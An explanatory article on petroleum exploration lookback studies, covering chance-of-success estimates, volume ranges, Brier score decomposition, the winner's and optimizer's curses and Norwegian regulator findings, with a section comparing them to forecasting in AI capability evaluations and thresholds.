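# What petroleum exploration lookback studies teach about calibrating AI capability forecasts

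## How oil explorers and AI evaluators make predictions

Petroleum exploration is the search for underground accumulations of oil and gas. Geologists judge where an accumulation may lie from older wells and from seismic surveys, which record the echoes of sound waves sent into the ground. Only drilling can show whether they are right, and a single well may cost tens of millions of dollars. Before a company commits to drilling, its staff write down how likely they think a discovery is and how much oil or gas they expect it to hold.

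A lookback is a systematic comparison of such recorded predictions with what later happened. Oil companies, government regulators and independent researchers have done lookbacks for about forty years. For example, *Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes in Mexico in 2018–2022* (Milkov, 2022) compares 21 companies' predictions with the results of their wells, using only open sources.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem when they test new models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Their conclusions are part measurement and part forecast, and the forecasts have a much shorter track record than those of oil explorers.

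The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, in *Exploration look-back analyses*, concluded that the industry overestimates the volume in its prospects and underestimates the probability of success. Many discoveries also fell outside the ranges companies had stated. Companies' own studies are often more favourable. For example, Rudolph and Goulding (2017), in *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results*, judged ExxonMobil's predictions objective overall, though very uncertain for any single well.

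### An invented prospect

A prospect is a mapped underground feature that may hold oil or gas and that a company could drill. Lantern, an invented example, is an arch in the rock layers beneath a shallow sea. A well there would be a wildcat, an exploration well drilled to find a new accumulation of oil or gas.

For Lantern to contain oil, several conditions must hold. A nearby source rock, rich in organic matter, must have been hot enough for long enough to generate oil, and the oil must have migrated into the arch. The arch must contain a reservoir, a rock porous enough to store oil and let it flow. It must also form a trap, a shape that stops oil from escaping upwards, with a seal of tight rock above. If any of these is missing, the well will be a dry hole, one that finds no producible oil or gas.

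The Lantern team puts the probability of adequate source and migration at 0.8, of reservoir at 0.75, and of trap and seal at 0.5. Multiplying the three gives a geological chance of success of 0.30, which is the probability that the well finds oil or gas that will flow.

BP adopted this kind of multiplication in the late 1970s, according to *15 Years of Prospect Risk Assessment in BP* (Harper, 2000). The product falls quickly as conditions are added. *Explicating a Gut Feel* (Goldstein, 1994) gives the example of five conditions, each with a 50% chance, which together leave a 3% chance of an oil discovery. The method also assumes that the conditions are independent. If one geological event could spoil both the reservoir and the trap, a team that lowers both probabilities to account for it counts the same risk twice. The US Geological Survey took care to avoid this error in its 1995 estimates.

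The inputs are judgements, and two competent teams may well disagree about them. *Lookup Tables for Estimation of the Probability of Geological Success* describes how Sasol Petroleum International tried to reduce such disagreement by using written criteria to assign probabilities to six geological factors. A column in AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, recommends that each member of a review group write down an estimate before the group settles on one. It also recommends spending the most time on the weakest factor. At Lantern, raising the trap probability from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the chance of success from 30% to 36%, while raising the source probability from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase it only to about 34%.

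Another check is the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable cases. If 18 of 45 earlier wells in similar rocks nearby had found oil, the base rate would be 40%, and the team would need a reason to rate Lantern lower.

### How much oil, if there is any

The team estimates volume separately, assuming that the well succeeds. *Drilling an exploration prospect downdip* (Schneider, Citron and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual calculation. It multiplies the volume of rock in the trap by the share that is good reservoir, the share of that reservoir made up of pores, the share of the pores filled with oil, and the share of the oil that a company can bring to the surface. A last correction allows for oil shrinking as it leaves the pressure of the reservoir. Since every input is uncertain, a computer draws a value for each from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this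 many times (20,000 in the paper's example).

The result is a spread of possible volumes, usually lopsided, with many modest outcomes and a few very large ones. Explorers summarise it with three figures. P90, the low figure, is the volume that the outcome has a 90% chance of exceeding. The chance is 50% for P50 and 10% for P10, the high figure. For Lantern, P90, P50 and P10 are 20, 60 and 180 million barrels.

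The average of the whole spread lies above P50 because the rare large outcomes raise it. Swanson's rule, a common shortcut, estimates this average by adding 30% of P90, 40% of P50 and 30% of P10. For Lantern that gives 6 + 24 + 54 = 84 million barrels. This is the success-case volume, the amount expected if the well is a discovery. Multiplying it by the 30% chance of success gives a risked volume of about 25 million barrels. A company that drills many prospects can add up their risked volumes and compare the total with what it found. The risked volume is not a prediction for Lantern alone, which has a 70% chance of yielding nothing.

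Rose (2003), in *A Lot to the Project*, warned against treating a 30% chance of success as a 30% chance of finding the average volume. In Rose's worked example, the chance of finding at least the average volume was 8%. At Lantern, it is about 10%, and the chance of finding at least 180 million barrels is 3%.

### Enough to pay

In an offshore play, the chance of finding hydrocarbons may be large while the chance of finding enough to justify a platform is small, according to an article on field size in the Oil & Gas Journal. The journal separates geological chance, the probability of reasonable flow, from economic chance, the probability of commercial production.

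To convert a geological chance of success into an economic one, a team needs to know the smallest field worth developing. Schneider and colleagues define this as the size at which future income just covers future costs, ignoring money already spent. In their example, 66% of the possible discoveries exceed that size, so a 50% geological chance becomes a 33% commercial chance. For Lantern, suppose the smallest field worth developing is 60 million barrels, the same as the P50. Half of the possible discoveries would then be large enough, so the economic chance of success would be 15%, half the geological chance.

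The meaning of "success" varies, which matters when comparing studies. By 1989, a training course described in another AAPG Explorer article taught three stages of success: geological, commercial and economic. A discovery can repay the cost of developing it without repaying the cost of the search.

The decision to drill depends on the economic chance. Suppose the Lantern well costs $60 million and an economic discovery would be worth an average of $600 million after that cost. The expected value is 0.15 × 600 − 0.85 × 60, or $39 million, so the well is worth drilling. This would remain true as long as the economic chance stayed above about 9%. If the team had mistakenly used the geological chance, it would have calculated an expected value of $138 million.

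At many larger companies, an assurance team separate from the prospect's technical team reviews the predictions before this decision. *Recommended practices in exploration assurance* (Bond, Citron and Weaver, 2022) explains that the technical team usually keeps responsibility for the final numbers and records any disagreement, though at some companies the assurance team sets them. Years can pass between prediction and drilling, so a lookback depends on a written record of the last estimate made before the well was drilled.

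The record should also state where the well will go, because an estimate for one location can't be fairly scored against a well drilled at another. In the example from Schneider and colleagues, moving the well from the crest of the structure to a point lower on its flank cuts the chance of a discovery from 50% to 43%, though a discovery there would probably be larger.

### The result, and how to misread it

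The company drills Lantern and finds oil that flows. Some months later it estimates the discovery at 45 million barrels.

| Quantity | Before drilling | After drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Geological chance of success | 30% | Success: the oil flows |
| Economic chance of success | 15% | Failure: below the 60 million barrels needed |
| Success-case volume | 84 million barrels | 45 million barrels, about half |
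| P90 to P10 range | 20 to 180 million barrels | Inside the range |
| Risked volume | 25 million barrels | 45 million barrels, well above |

Depending on the row, the same well can count in a lookback as a success or a failure, and its volume as above or below expectation. Each verdict is valid, but the comparison is wrong if someone takes the prediction from one row and the outcome from another.

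Suppose the company drills 100 prospects like Lantern, each with a 30% geological chance and a 15% economic chance. Forty find producible oil, and 20 of those are large enough to develop. Both sets of predictions were too pessimistic, since they implied 30 geological successes and 15 economic ones. But an analyst who compares the 30% geological chance with the 20 economic successes will wrongly conclude that the company was too optimistic. Comparing the 15% economic chance with the 40 geological successes would make the company look much more pessimistic than it was.

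Published results can be hard to compare because some studies measure economic chance and others geological chance. Rudolph and Goulding's summary uses the term "chance of success", while Bond and colleagues specify that the ExxonMobil study compared the predicted economic chance for 553 prospects with the actual economic success rate. A reader who compares that result with a study of geological chance cannot tell from the two figures alone which forecasters did better.

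With enough wells, a lookback can check whether explorers worry about the right causes of failure, as well as whether their overall chance of success is right. Six months after drilling a wildcat, Norwegian operators report to the regulator what they predicted and what they found. When a target is dry, they also give the cause, such as a missing reservoir, failed migration or a failed trap. These causes remain partly a matter of opinion, since several conditions may fail together.

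### Calibration, resolution and coverage

The result of a single well is weak evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate, because a 30% forecast is consistent with either success or failure. Judging forecasters requires many cases and more than one standard.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a company gives 100 prospects a 30% chance each and about 30 succeed, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, however. In a region where 40% of wells find oil, a team could give every prospect a 40% chance and be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would not help anyone choose where to drill.

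That team's forecasts lack resolution, which is how well forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Suppose a second team in the same region gives half of its 100 prospects a 70% chance and the other half 10%, and that 35 of the first 50 and 5 of the second 50 succeed. It has the same 40 discoveries and is just as well calibrated, but its forecasts are far more useful because a company could have used them to skip most of the dry holes.

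The corresponding measure for volume estimates is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. The range from P90 to P10 should contain 80% of discoveries, with 10% below it and 10% above. Dry holes do not count, because the range assumes a discovery. Bond and colleagues use a finer check, dividing each predicted spread into five equally likely parts. If the estimates are unbiased, each part should contain 20% of discoveries. Too many discoveries in the lowest part suggest that the estimates were too high, while too many at both ends suggest that the ranges were too narrow. Poor coverage alone could result from either fault.

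### From a test score to a capability threshold

An AI developer's counterpart to the prospect file is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, mostly in areas where the ability could cause serious harm. In another invented case, a developer gives a new model 100 tasks that each require breaking into a practice computer network. The model completes 25 with a plain instruction. The developer then improves the instructions, adds software tools and allows more computing time, and the model completes 45. This effort to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to elicit it.

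People at the developer next have to decide what the 45 means, using it as one input to their judgement. Many developers have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels named High and Critical and covers biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, has separate sections for the evaluations behind each threshold, additional tests that are only informative, threat modelling (working out how someone might cause harm), and safeguards.

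Evaluators have to judge further beyond the test score in some subjects than in others. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity for the first time. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that during expert-led testing the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. In this case the testers saw the model do much of what the threshold describes. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, according to a PyTorchKR summary of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

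Evaluators cannot run such a direct demonstration in biology. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This is a question of uplift, the improvement in people's performance caused by access to an AI model, and scores on written questions do not measure it. In 2025 OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology. It wrote in the model's system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way and was taking a precautionary approach.

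### Three kinds of claim

Statements about dangerous capabilities mix three claims that need different evidence.

- **What the model scores now.** "This model completes 45 of 100 network tasks with these tools." This is a measurement. It can be mistaken, through weak elicitation or a faulty test, but the remedy is a better test of the same model.
- **What later models will score, and when.** "By the end of next year, some model will complete 80 of the 100." This is a forecast, and a later test can settle it, provided that the forecaster has fixed the date, the tasks and the permitted tools.
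- **What harm the ability would make possible.** "With a model that completes 80, criminals of ordinary skill could enter hospital networks that now keep them out." This is also a forecast, about people and defences as much as about the model.

The first claim is like the seismic survey in petroleum exploration. A lookback scores the team's later prediction about the well, not the quality of the survey.

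Events can settle the second kind of claim quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that the new models were High in cybersecurity but short of Critical, the framework's highest level. Anyone who then estimated the probability that an OpenAI model would reach Critical by the end of the year would have had an answer by September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that by November two further models had the Critical rating and one of them had also reached High in self-improvement, which none of the GPT-5.6 models had. These ratings are OpenAI's own judgements, so a forecast about them is partly a forecast of how OpenAI will interpret its own tests.

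The third kind is harder to score, because safeguards may prevent the outcome that would have settled it. A threshold decision may also come without a probability to check. When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence, it chose the safer course, much as a company might prepare for high pressure in a well without expecting to meet it. The decision would not be a failed forecast if the model turned out to give novices no meaningful help. To score a forecast, an auditor would need to know what probability OpenAI had assigned to the model being able to give such help.

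## How a lookback measures bias, and how many cases it needs

The simplest test of the probabilities a company has recorded for its wells is to add them up. The sum is the number of discoveries the company should expect. Twenty prospects like Lantern, each with a 30% geological chance of success, imply 20 × 0.30 = 6 discoveries. The chances do not have to be equal, so ten wells at 10% and ten at 50% also imply 6.

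Even if every probability is right, the count will often miss 6 by luck. The usual measure of that luck is the variance, which is p(1 − p) for a single well with probability p, or 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for a 30% well. Variances add when the wells are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the others, so 20 such wells have a variance of 4.2. The square root of this, about 2, is the standard deviation, a typical distance between the count and its expected value.

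A result of 3 or 9 discoveries would therefore be weak evidence of bias, because a perfectly calibrated company would find 3 or fewer, or 9 or more, in about 22% of such programmes. Analysts conventionally begin to suspect bias at about two standard deviations, which here means 2 or fewer discoveries, or 10 or more.

### How many wells are enough

The number of wells a lookback needs depends on how small a bias it should detect and how often the analyst is willing to be wrong. A significance level of 5% means accepting a 5% risk of reporting a bias where none exists. A power of 80% means that a real bias of the chosen size would show up in 80% of lookbacks. If p₀ is the stated chance and p₁ the true success rate, the standard approximation is

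n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal (bell-shaped) curve and correspond to the two error rates.

| Stated chance | True success rate | Wells needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | about 680 |
| 30% | 40% | about 170 |
| 30% | 50% | about 43 |
| 30% | 60% | about 19 |

Detecting a gap half as large between the forecast and true success rates takes roughly four times as many wells. With 170 wells, a 30% forecast implies 51 discoveries with a standard deviation of 6, while a true rate of 40% would produce about 68, a difference that luck alone would seldom explain.

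Checking whether a company has improved takes even more wells, because the analyst has to estimate two success rates. At the same error rates, the analyst needs about 360 wells in each period to tell a 30% success rate in the first from a 40% rate in the second.

These figures assume independence, but wells in the same area often share a source rock or a seal. If the results of any two wells have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation for 20 wells rises from 2 to about 3.5, and the 20 wells carry about as much information as 7 independent ones. Adding more wells with the same correlation helps less and less, and no number of them carries more information than 10 independent wells. A lookback over many unrelated basins therefore gives a more reliable estimate of bias than one of the same size in a single basin. Results from AI models built by similar methods may also be correlated.

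Analysts can also find bias that isn't there if they divide the wells into groups, such as by basin or by team. If they test ten groups separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

Few companies drill enough wells to measure their bias reliably. Westwood Energy's *Prospect risk and benchmarking report* notes that companies with small programmes struggle to assemble a statistically significant number of wells, and that the fall in exploration after the 2014 oil price crash made this worse. Scoring the components of each forecast as well as the whole partly remedies this. Peel and Brooks (2016) point out in *A practical guide to the use of success versus failure statistics* that a well can confirm the predicted reservoir even when the prospect fails for another reason. A dry hole may therefore settle two or three component forecasts, though they are not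 independent of one another.

### Bins and the Brier score

A company can predict the right number of discoveries even if it is too pessimistic about its safest prospects and too optimistic about its riskiest, because the errors can offset each other. To check for this, analysts sort the wells into bins by stated probability, such as 0–20% and 21–40%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the success rate there. Sorting leaves fewer wells for each comparison. In the lookback on Mexican wells, only 2 of 80 fell in the highest bin.

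The Brier score avoids bins by scoring each forecast separately. It is the average, over all the wells, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a discovery counted as 1 and a dry hole as 0. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the well finds oil and 0.09 if it does not.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the lowest (best) expected score by stating the probability they believe. A geologist who thinks a prospect has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by writing 30%, but 0.25 by writing 10% or 50%. A company that rewarded geologists by this score would give them no reason to overstate or understate their probabilities.

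In 1973 Murphy, a meteorologist, showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the overall success rate multiplied by one minus that rate. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of wells. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's success rate and the overall rate, weighted the same way. The name "reliability" is confusing because a high value is bad. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest "miscalibration" as a better label.

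Both teams in the earlier example were perfectly calibrated, but the first gave all 100 prospects a 40% chance, while the second gave half of them 70% and the other half 10%. Suppose a third team sorted the prospects the same way as the second but gave the better group only 40%.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
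| 70% and 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 40% and 10% | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.195 |

The third team expected 25 discoveries and the region produced 40, so a simple count would show that the team was badly biased. It still scores better than the first team, whose total was exactly right, because it could tell good prospects from bad ones. Its fault is also easier to correct, since a manager who knew its record could read its 40% forecasts as 70%.

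Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the split amounts to comparing the original forecasts, the same forecasts after this kind of correction, and a simple benchmark such as the overall success rate. Reliability is how much the correction would improve the score, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the benchmark.

How skilful a forecaster looks depends a good deal on the benchmark. Using a related score, Siegert found that forecasts of European summer temperatures had almost twice as much resolution against the long-run average as against a benchmark that also used the previous year's temperature. In oil exploration, Westwood Energy reports that success rates typically rise and discoveries shrink as an area matures, so a forecaster who knew only how mature each area was could look skilful against a single worldwide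 average.

Small samples distort the split. Suppose a perfectly calibrated company drills 20 wells, four in each of five bins at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Luck alone would give it an average reliability of about 0.04, nearly as bad as the third team's real bias. If every well had its own bin, each success rate would be 0% or 100%, and the corrected forecasts would look perfect. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition*, a split calculated from past cases overstates what recalibration could achieve.

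The split also works best for repeated events of one kind. Merkle and Hartman studied a geopolitical tournament whose questions ranged from elections to disease outbreaks, with different numbers of possible answers. An overall base rate means little across such different questions, and it changes with the order in which the organisers list the answers. Wells are more alike, provided the analyst does not mix geological with economic success.

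### Ranges, totals and rankings

For volumes, the first check is coverage, the share of discoveries whose actual volume falls between the forecast P90 and P10. It should be about 80%, or 16 of 20 discoveries, with a standard deviation of 1.8 discoveries. By the same formula as before, telling 80% coverage from 60% takes about 36 discoveries, and telling it from 70% takes about 137. At a 30% success rate, finding 36 discoveries takes about 120 wells.

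A team can always improve its coverage by stating wider ranges, so an analyst should also look at their width. One measure is P10 divided by P90, which is 9 for Lantern. Westwood Energy found reported ratios from 1.5 to 41.5, with an average of 8.3. A team that reports a ratio of 1.5 is claiming to know the volume to within a narrow margin before drilling, while a ratio of 41.5 rules out very little. The continuous ranked probability score, which Siegert also discusses, compares the whole predicted spread with the outcome, so it penalises both narrow ranges that miss and wide ones that are uninformative. It has the same units as the forecast, here barrels.

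Companies often prefer to compare their total risked volume with the total volume they found. This comparison includes the dry holes and directly tests whether the programme delivered what its planners promised, but it is noisy. Suppose that each Lantern-like discovery holds 20, 60 or 180 million barrels, with the weights used in Swanson's rule. Twenty such wells have a total risked volume of about 500 million barrels. The standard deviation of the volume found is about 235 million barrels, or 47% of that total, compared with about a third of the expected value for the number of discoveries. Reducing it to 10% would take about 430 wells.

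A forecast total can also be accurate because errors in its parts cancel out. Suppose a company gives 100 prospects a 30% chance each and an average success-case volume of 84 million barrels. It expects 30 discoveries and 2,520 million barrels. It makes 60 discoveries averaging 42 million barrels, which also comes to 2,520 million. The company estimated half the correct chance of success and twice the correct volume per discovery. Most independent studies have found errors in these two directions.

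Errors in individual prospects can cancel as well. Take five invented wells, with volumes in millions of barrels.

| Well | Risked volume | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 150 |
| E | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

No single well is expected to match its risked volume, but the total matches exactly only because of well D. Without it, the company would have found 50 million barrels against a prediction of 170 million.

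The Cumulative Area Test instead measures how well the company ranked its prospects. The analyst lists the wells from the largest risked volume to the smallest and keeps a running total of the volumes found. In this example, the totals after one, two, three and four wells are 0, 40, 40 and 190. In a random order, they would average 40, 80, 120 and 160. In the best possible order, with the largest discovery first, they would be 150, 190, 200 and 200.

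These totals form three lines on a graph. The score is the area between the actual line and the random one, divided by the area between the best line and the random one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one equal to chance, and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. Here the differences from the random totals add up to −130 for the actual order and 340 for the best, so the score is −0.38. The company ranked its prospects worse than chance, even though it predicted its total exactly.

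Like the total, this score depends heavily on the biggest discoveries. If the company had given well D a risked volume of 70 million barrels instead of 30 million, the score would have been 0.82. With only a few wells, neither figure is good evidence of skill.

### What a handful of wells can show

Analysts often have too few wells to trust a raw success rate. If the only well drilled in an area found oil, the success rate is 100%, but nobody would give the next well a 100% chance. Peel and Brooks recommend the rule of succession, which Laplace published in 1774. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success next time at

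(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record turns one success in one well into an estimated success rate of 2/3, or 67%. Nine successes in ten wells give 83%, and none in three gives 20%.

Peel and Brooks explain the reasoning with a puzzle. A bag holds three coins: one with two heads, one with two tails and one normal. Someone draws a coin, tosses it and gets heads. Two of the three heads in the bag are on the double-headed coin, so the chance that this coin was drawn is 2/3, and the chance that it was the normal one is 1/3. The chance of heads on a second toss of the same coin is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. One good result raises the estimate but doesn't make success certain. Laplace's rule applies the same logic when the unknown chance could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start.

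The correction matters most when there are few wells and nearly all of them had the same result. In one of Peel and Brooks's examples, a prospect depends on oil being held back by a salt weld, a place where a layer of salt has thinned almost to nothing. Three of four similar welds had sealed, so the rule gives 67% instead of 75%. With more than eight wells, the difference is usually below ten percentage points. For the 18 successes in 45 wells near Lantern, the correction raises the base rate only from 40.0% to 40.4%. In Peel and Brooks's experience, many geoscientists use the past success rate uncorrected, if they look at it at all.

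This method assumes that every chance of success is equally likely at the start, which amounts to a 50% forecast before any drilling and is too high for most wildcats. Peel and Brooks suggest adjusting the result to reflect wider experience. In their example, two local successes out of two give 75%, but the worldwide rate for that type of trap is 20%, and they settle on 35–40%. A more formal version replaces the two imaginary wells with a larger imaginary record. Ten wells with two successes would represent the worldwide rate, and adding the two local successes gives 4 out of 12, or 33%.

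No formula helps if the past wells are a poor guide to the next one. In part of the Gulf of Mexico, Peel and Brooks counted 10 large structures that companies had drilled, 4 of them successfully. The raw success rate is 40% and the rule gives 42%, but they rejected both for the next prospect because companies had already drilled all the obvious large structures, and any left would be deeper or subtler. They were more willing to apply a 40% success rate from Thai waters to a neighbouring area that a border dispute with Cambodia had kept almost undrilled, because nobody had yet drilled its best prospects.

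### Only drilled prospects give results

The same kind of selection affects the lookback itself. If a company assesses 100 prospects and drills 20, the other 80 forecasts may never be tested. A company that wrongly gave a good prospect a 5% chance will probably not drill it, so the mistake will not appear in the record. Another company may eventually drill there, but a lookback mostly measures the forecasts that led to drilling.

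Selection also biases the forecasts whose outcomes become known. The classic account comes from auctions for drilling rights. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) credits the idea to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Suppose several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Their estimates of its value are right on average, but some are too high and some too low. The company with the highest estimate will tend to bid the most and win. Each company therefore tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued, even if its estimates are unbiased across all the tracts it bid on. *On Competitive Bidding* supported this argument with a formal model and extended it to more general conditions.

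The winner's curse gets worse with more bidders. Capen and colleagues wrote that a company might feel fine about beating two or three rivals but should feel ill about beating 50.

Their evidence included the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Thaler says these gaps do not prove that anyone behaved irrationally, but they show how widely companies' views of the same tract could differ.

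Later studies of the leases reached mixed results. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases that the government sold in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969. They found that 62% were dry and 22% were profitable, with an average loss of about $192,000 per lease at a 12.5% discount rate. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and concluded that companies had made money overall. But they calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Thaler distinguishes between winners who lose money and winners who merely earn less than they expected. Only the second, milder form matters for a lookback, and the evidence for it is stronger.

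The winner's curse can outweigh a bias in the opposite direction. In an experiment, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. On average, the students underestimated the value at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

### The best-looking of three

A company suffers from this effect even without rivals if it compares several of its own options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) works through their simplest case.

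An analyst separately estimates the values of three options, each of which has a true value of zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. But the analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too high by about 0.85 on average. The average error is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

The result also holds when the options are unequal. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that, if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option never beats its estimate on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, or the analyst would not have chosen it, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does, and the best option's excess averages zero because its estimate is unbiased.

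Real differences between the options shrink the disappointment, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For true values of −1, 0 and 1, their original paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced this figure to a simulation error and raised it to 0.54 in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. The disappointment is that large even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, it falls to 0.21. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment that comes from choosing the highest estimate. If the same mistaken assumption raises all three estimates equally, it does not change which one is highest. The chosen estimate will still be wrong, but because of the assumption rather than the choice.

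A shortfall in a lookback therefore doesn't prove that the estimates were biased. Suppose a company repeatedly picks the prospect with the highest estimate from a set of three. Each prospect would hold 84 million barrels if it succeeded, and the company's estimates are unbiased, with a standard error of 30 million barrels. The estimates for the chosen prospects will average about 84 + 0.85 × 30, or 109 million barrels. When those wells succeed, the company will find 77% of what it predicted.

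The curse should also affect chances of success, since a company that prefers prospects with high chances will tend to drill those whose chances it has overstated. The curse may explain part of the industry's tendency to overestimate volumes, but it makes the tendency to understate chances of success harder to explain. If drilled prospects succeed more often than predicted despite this selection, geologists probably understated the chances originally by more than the lookback shows. Alternatively, managers may choose wells using good information that was not included in the recorded probabilities.

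Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar options, and to pull harder when the estimate is less certain. In the simplest version, the weight on the new estimate is the variance of true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation errors. The rest of the weight goes on the average. Suppose prospects in an area average 60 million barrels, with a standard deviation of 30 million, and the estimation errors also have a standard deviation of 30 million. The weight on the new estimate is then one half, and an estimate of 120 million becomes 90 million. If the errors had a standard deviation of 60 million, the weight would be one fifth and the estimate would fall to 72 million. The statistics blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) describes a little-noticed paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that used the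 same kind of method.

Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get these figures from somewhere. Past lookbacks are an obvious source, but they cover only the prospects that companies chose to drill, so a company should keep its estimates for the ones it rejects too.

It should also make the correction only once. In AAPG Explorer's *Bidding science saved*, Capen recalled how Atlantic Refining, as the company was then called, reacted in the 1960s after overbidding at a sale. The geologists lowered their chances of success, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and the research department cut the bids by another 30% or so, each unaware of the others' cuts. At the next sale the company bought nothing. It later estimated what a lease was worth and then, as a separate step, bid roughly 30% of that value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. A lookback needs the same separation,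 because an estimate that several departments have quietly adjusted no longer shows what the geologists believed.

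## What regulators and independent researchers found when wells were drilled

Oil companies applying for a licence to explore off Norway must estimate the volume of petroleum in each prospect they have mapped. The state awards exploration areas through competitions called licensing rounds. In 1997 the regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate (now the Norwegian Offshore Directorate), compared estimates from the eighth to the fourteenth rounds with the discoveries that followed. On average, the companies had overestimated the size of the discoveries by a factor of 2.2. They had usually given a range as well, but only two in ten discoveries fell inside it.

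These estimates carry an extra bias because companies competing for an area have a reason to describe large prospects there. The regulator acknowledges that such strategic considerations can influence the figures, so it started a joint project with the industry to compare forecasts by operators, the companies that run wells on behalf of their partners, with the results of 195 wildcats from 1990–97. The overstatement was no smaller, at 2.5 times, so competition for licences is unlikely to be the main cause. It was worst for oil. A study of wildcats from 1998–2007 also found an overstatement of 2.5 times, even though companies had mapped most of those prospects with three-dimensional seismic surveys.

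| Forecasts studied | Source of the forecasts | Average overstatement | Discoveries inside the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th–14th licensing rounds | Licence applications | 2.2 times | 2 in 10 |
| 195 wildcats, 1990–97 | Joint project with the industry | 2.5 times | – |
| Wildcats, 1998–2007 | Operators' reports after drilling | 2.5 times | – |
| Oil discoveries, 2007–16 | Operators' reports, by target | 1.4 times | 58% |
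| Gas discoveries, 2007–16 | Operators' reports, by target | 2.1 times | 47% |

The regulator warns against directly comparing the last two rows, which look like progress, with the earlier studies. The earlier studies used one estimate per well, while the latest study counts drilling targets, and a well can have several. Suppose a company forecasts 60 million barrels in an upper target and 40 million in a lower one, then finds 50 million in the upper target and nothing in the lower. The company forecast 100 million barrels for the whole well, so it overstated the result by a factor of 2. Counting by target excludes the dry one, which reduces the factor to 1.2.

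The latest study also left out surprise discoveries, which had no forecast. It counted only the main product of each target, ignoring gas found with oil or oil found with gas. For oil, it compared the forecast and actual totals in the rock, including oil that no company could recover.

For oil, 36% of discoveries fell below the stated range and 6% above it, instead of 10% on each side, so the forecasts were mostly too high. For gas, 37% fell below and 16% above, so the ranges were clearly too narrow as well as too high. A rough calculation can separate the two faults if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A company that stated a P10 nine times its P90, as in the Lantern example, would have needed a ratio of about 19 for oil and about 70 for gas, even after correcting the centre of its forecast.

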